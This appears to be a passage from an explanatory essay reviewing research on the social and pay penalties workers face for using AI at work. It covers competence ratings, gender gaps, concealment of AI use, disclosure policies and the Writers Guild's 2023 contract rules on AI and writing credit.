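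These are guesses about imagined technology from a very small sample. Only two of the restaurant workers had tried ChatGPT, and none of the doctors reported using AI to treat patients. Most of the restaurant workers were in Europe and most of the doctors in Asia, so region may explain some of the differences between the occupations.

Ghosh and colleagues' summary also makes the expectations look gloomier than they were. When a group split between "no change" and "decline", they counted the result as a decline, reasoning that any expected loss indicates a risk. They therefore reported that doctors generally expected less credit, although only four of the eight did. In the abstract, they also report that IT and healthcare workers expected their social image to suffer, although five of the eight IT workers and six of the eight doctors expected no change. The reasons people gave in the interviews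 are more useful, because researchers can test them on larger groups.

### Judging the person and the work

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. Dolan (2025), in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, describes one in which 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. Participants rated the AI users as lazier and less competent, diligent and independent than the other two groups. Needing help therefore does not fully explain the lower ratings. The result was the same whatever the employee's age, gender or occupation.

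These impressions affected hiring too. In another experiment, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. Their pay depended on how well the chosen candidate performed a task. Managers who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who never used it, while managers who used it frequently preferred the daily users. At least one of these groups must have based its choices on something other than the candidates' likely performance.

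The participants knew the employees only from a short description. Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker for someone with a long-standing reputation for hard work.

An experiment at a large Chinese technology company came closer to real work. In 2025, Phyliss Jia Gai, Jiayi Hou and Yanping Tu asked 1,026 engineers to review identical computer code. They told some reviewers that a man had written it and others that a woman had, with or without AI. Çıtak (2025), in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*, reports how much the mention of AI lowered the author's competence rating on an 11-point scale:

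| Who judged whom | Drop in points | Drop in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| All reviewers, all authors | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| All reviewers, male author | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| All reviewers, female author | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Reviewers who did not use the company's AI tool | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Reviewers who used it | no clear change | 0.02 |
| Men who did not use it, female author | 1.79 | 0.89 |

The reviewers thought less of the engineer, but their ratings of the code hardly changed. They credited women with 35 percent of the AI-assisted work and men with 40 percent. This gap in credit did not explain women's lower competence ratings, which is good evidence that credit and perceived competence are separate judgments.

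In *'Competence penalty'*, an HR Reporter interview, Gai says that men's ratings did not fall at all. Çıtak's figures show that they fell, but only half as far as women's. Pringle (2026) reports a similar bias in a test with identical AI-written résumés, where people judged the woman's use of AI more harshly than the man's.

Reif and colleagues found no such difference between men and women, possibly because they described employees in many occupations. Gai and colleagues studied software engineering, where women are a minority and already face doubts about their competence. They expect men to be judged more harshly where men are the minority. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment in a mostly female workplace, for example with nurses' patient notes. If women were still judged more harshly there, the minority-status explanation would be wrong.

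### Less pay for the same work

*The AI Penalization Effect* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2025) describes 11 experiments. In the first, 303 people imagined hiring a graphic designer to make an advertisement, a job that would take about an hour. They offered $47 on average, but $33 if the designer had asked to use AI.

Two of the experiments used real money. In one, 140 people divided a $1 bonus among four workers who had each written a social media post. The researchers picked two of the workers at random and labeled them as AI users. Those two received 35 cents between them, and the other two 65 cents. In the other experiment, 505 people each set a bonus of up to $5 for one worker. They gave $3.27 on average, but $2.28 if they believed the worker had used AI, a cut of about 30 percent. The cut was almost the same for the imaginary designer. However, the people setting the bonuses were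 online volunteers handing out the researchers' money, and they did not have to worry that a good worker might quit.

Some pay differences are easier to defend because the employer provided the AI tool. Kim and colleagues asked 401 people to imagine that their employees' productivity had risen slightly. With no explanation for the rise, 79 percent would have increased pay, compared with 52 percent when the cause was an AI tool the employer had provided. Such an employer has a reasonable claim to some of the benefit, though the experiment does not show how much.

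Kim and colleagues also compared help from AI with help from a person. People offered a designer $48.60 for working alone, $35.30 for working with AI and $53.60 for working with another designer. The researchers conclude that people penalize workers for using AI in particular, not for getting help in general. This is probably right, since Reif and colleagues found the same for judgments of competence. But people may have offered more for the pair because two designers would have to share the fee.

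The proposed reason for the lower pay is that people think AI users deserve less credit. In one experiment, lower credit accounted statistically for about $6 of an $11 gap in pay. However, participants answered the questions about credit after setting the payment, so some may have been justifying the amount they had chosen.

Lower credit was linked to a smaller cut in pay when a contract covered the bonus. Kim and colleagues told participants about a company that usually paid its web designer a $100 bonus for extra tasks. Some participants read that the bonus was only a custom, while others read that it was written into the designer's employment contract. The reduction in the bonus associated with lower credit was about $27 when the bonus was a custom and $17 when it was in the contract. Freelancers and people who depend on discretionary bonuses therefore have more to lose than people with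 fixed pay.

### Whether the penalty fades

In 13 experiments, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. The effect was smaller among people who liked technology, but it did not disappear. Schilke and Reimann expect it to last even as more people use AI and become familiar with it.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) tested this on 447 Microsoft engineers, 98 percent of whom used AI to write code. In October and November 2025, each engineer reviewed four pieces of code. Labels described the author as junior or very senior, and as having used AI or not. The AI label lowered ratings of the author's competence by 0.07 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study was large enough to rule out a penalty as big as the one in the Chinese experiment.

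Some reviewers may have missed the label, which was part of a short message describing the code. Reviewers mentioned AI in their written feedback in 12 percent of the reviews with the label and 3 percent of those without it, so at least some noticed it. The study also kept the author's gender unclear, so it cannot show whether reviewers still penalized women but not men.

The same reviewers did penalize junior engineers. When the label named a junior author, they rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure, and the author as less skillful. Despite widespread use of AI, the author's seniority still affected how they judged the code.

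An experiment from spring 2026 shows that widespread use of AI does not always remove the penalty for using it. The software company Atlassian showed 961 American office workers the same email from an imaginary colleague. Those who learned that the colleague had used AI were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project. Yet in a separate Atlassian survey, 94 percent of office workers had used AI in the previous month. The company also reports that people rated the AI user as "10x lazier", but this ratio means little without the starting level, since it could mean an increase from 0.5 to 5 percent of raters or from 5 to 50 percent.

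When a colleague said that AI had helped support the team and the client, 51 percent recommended that colleague, compared with 43 percent when the reason was saving time. A colleague who gave either reason did much worse than one who said nothing about AI.

Atlassian found that people who said their workplace celebrated AI use rated AI users as barely lazier than others, and even as more efficient. But Atlassian did not assign people to workplaces at random. Workplaces that celebrate AI use are more common among technology companies, whose staff may have thought well of AI users anyway.

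The kind of task may also explain why Microsoft's engineers were more tolerant. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people criticized AI use far less for practical tasks, such as writing code, than for social ones, where they took it as a sign that the person cared less. A reviewer can also check whether code works, while an email may partly show how much effort the sender made. This can't be the whole explanation, because the penalty that Reif and colleagues found disappeared when the job was to send personalized emails. People in that experiment may have seen a large batch of emails as a task for software.

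Patients may be slower than engineers to accept AI. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people judged advertisements for imaginary family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent, and were less willing to make an appointment with them. The penalty was larger among younger people, who generally use AI more, which suggests that familiarity alone does not remove it. The six doctors who told Ghosh and colleagues that AI would not change their public image may have been too optimistic.

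Together, the experiments suggest that the penalty fades when the people judging use AI for the same kind of work and their workplace approves of it. A programmer may therefore face a penalty from a client but not from colleagues.

### Why workers hide their use of AI

Workers often expect others to judge them for using AI. In Reif and colleagues' first experiment, 497 people imagined using either AI or an ordinary software tool at work. Those who imagined using AI expected others to see them as lazier and easier to replace, and said they would be less likely to mention using it. Anthropic (2025) had an AI system interview 1,000 workers from many occupations, and 69 percent brought up the stigma of using AI at work. A fact-checker whose colleague hated AI said, "I don't tell anyone my process." Coworkers may also help AI users less. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping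 Behaviour* found that people gave less help to colleagues who worked with AI.

By contrast, nearly 80 percent of workers in Atlassian's survey said they were open about their AI use with managers and peers. Both findings can be true, because someone can admit to using AI in general but not mention using it for a particular report. People who hide their AI use from a manager may also hide it when surveyed.

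The prices in Kim and colleagues' first experiment show how much a freelancer could gain by staying silent. A designer who takes an hour without AI earns $47 an hour. With AI, hourly earnings depend on how much time it saves and whether the client knows:

| Minutes per advertisement with AI | Client knows ($33 each) | Client does not know ($47 each) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $39.60 an hour | $56.40 an hour |
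| 40 | $49.50 an hour | $70.50 an hour |
| 30 | $66.00 an hour | $94.00 an hour |

A designer who tells clients about using AI gains from it only if it cuts the time per advertisement below about 42 minutes, while one who hides it gains from any time saved, unless the client finds out and stops hiring them. If most designers used AI, competition would probably lower the $47 price, leaving those who disclose it even worse off.

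When workers cannot hide their use of AI, some use it less. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 American freelancers in July 2025 to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. An evaluator would help choose 30 percent of them for a second job at twice the pay. The evaluator would see every worker's accuracy and, for some workers, also how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's. Workers whose AI use was visible switched to the AI's answer in 26.2 percent of cases, compared with 30.5 percent for the others, and they were less accurate overall (76.4 percent compared with 79.1 percent). They also spent longer on their first answers, but these were no more accurate.

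Almog had told everyone that the evaluator was instructed to judge only how accurate a worker would be in the next job, which would use the same AI. Telling workers that the evaluator knew about their good record did not help either. The workers mainly feared that relying on AI would suggest they lacked confidence in their own judgment.

Their fear was reasonable. Almog later had returning workers evaluate one another and tied each evaluator's pay to their eventual partner's accuracy. Although this gave evaluators a reason to reward accuracy alone, they also marked people down for following the AI. Three extra changes to match its recommendations lowered a worker's evaluation slightly more than one wrong answer did.

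Fear of judgment may also help explain who uses AI. A year after the Chinese technology company introduced its coding assistant, 43 percent of its male engineers and 31 percent of its female engineers had tried it. In a survey of 919 engineers, 61 percent of those who expected little or no penalty from their manager used the tool, compared with 33 percent of those who expected a large one. But most engineers expected very little penalty. On a seven-point scale, the expected penalty averaged 1.96 for women and 1.75 for men. The odds of using the tool were about 24 percent lower for each extra point on the scale, so the difference between women's and men's averages would lower women's use by only one or two percentage points. Most of the 12-percentage-point gap in use must have other causes, unless the survey missed fears that people did not want to admit.

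### Who needs to know that AI was used

Hidden AI use makes errors harder to catch. A reviewer who knows that AI did a calculation can look for the mistakes AI tends to make. This is one reason for Herrmann's rule that workers should know which of a colleague's contributions came from an AI system. Ghosh and colleagues also recommend dashboards that show how much of the work the person and the AI each did, so that people get credit for checking and correcting the AI's output. In Almog's experiment, however, people used AI less and performed worse when their use was visible, and these dashboards could have the same effect.

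Gai told HR Reporter that companies should not force people to disclose AI use, because those who fear judgment will avoid the tools or lie. Laura McDonough of the Future Skills Centre, a Canadian research organization, replied in the same article that openness is still important for now. Both concerns are reasonable, but they involve different people. A colleague who checks the work needs to know where AI was used, while a manager who decides on a bonus usually needs to know only how good the work was and how much effort went into checking it.

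A company could test whether fear of judgment keeps people from reporting their AI use by randomly dividing its teams into three groups. In the first, nobody sees a label for AI use. In the second, only the reviewer sees it, and in the third, the manager who sets bonuses sees it too. If it does, people in the second group should report their AI use more honestly than those in the third, and reviewers in the second group should catch more errors than reviewers in the first. The company would need computer records of AI use to check the reports, and would have to keep managers from seeing those records.

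### What the theory predicted

The interdependence claim implies that AI will change recognition, but not in which direction or for whom. It gave no basis for predicting that restaurant workers would expect higher standing, that women in software would lose more than men, or that Microsoft's engineers would not care.

The interviews suggest that AI should reduce the credit people receive when it does what others admired them for, and raise their standing when using it looks like a new skill. For example, doctors known for their memory would lose credit, while waiters who manage a robot would gain standing. Researchers could test this prediction by describing the same AI system to patients and customers and asking what they think of the doctor or waiter who uses it. The prediction would be wrong if waiters lost as much credit as doctors.

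Cherns's principle about rewards is more useful here. A company that wants people to use AI openly will have trouble if open users get smaller bonuses and worse projects. But Almog's experiment shows that the principle is hard to apply. The formal reward already fit the principle, and workers still reacted to how they thought the evaluator would privately judge them.

### Writers' credit in a contract

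Hollywood's screenwriters dealt with part of this problem by contract. In 2023, after a strike of nearly five months, the Writers Guild of America and the film and television studios agreed to a contract that set rules for AI and writing credit. It ran until May 1, 2026.

The writers worried that a studio could generate a poor script with AI and hire a writer to "rewrite" it. Rewriting pays less than writing an original script, and a writer who starts from someone else's material may receive a lesser credit. Under the 2023 agreement, AI-generated text did not count as literary material or source material. A writer who received an AI draft was therefore treated as the first writer for both credit and pay. If an original script paid $100,000 and a rewrite $40,000 (invented figures), a studio could not save $60,000 by generating a draft first.

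The agreement also required studios to tell writers when material they were given came from AI, and prohibited studios from making writers use it. Writers could choose to use AI if the studio agreed. The software could still produce the same draft, but the contract changed who got credit for the finished script. This is a good example of the choice claim, and of workers helping to design the social side of a technology before it was in general use.

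In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a contract reduced the pay penalty but didn't remove it. The guild's rules were probably stronger, because a union could enforce them and they depended less on a manager's opinion of what the writer deserved. They could protect a writer's credit and fee on a given script, but not the writer's reputation. A writer who wanted to use AI had to ask the studio, and a producer who thought less of the writer for asking could hire someone else for the next script.
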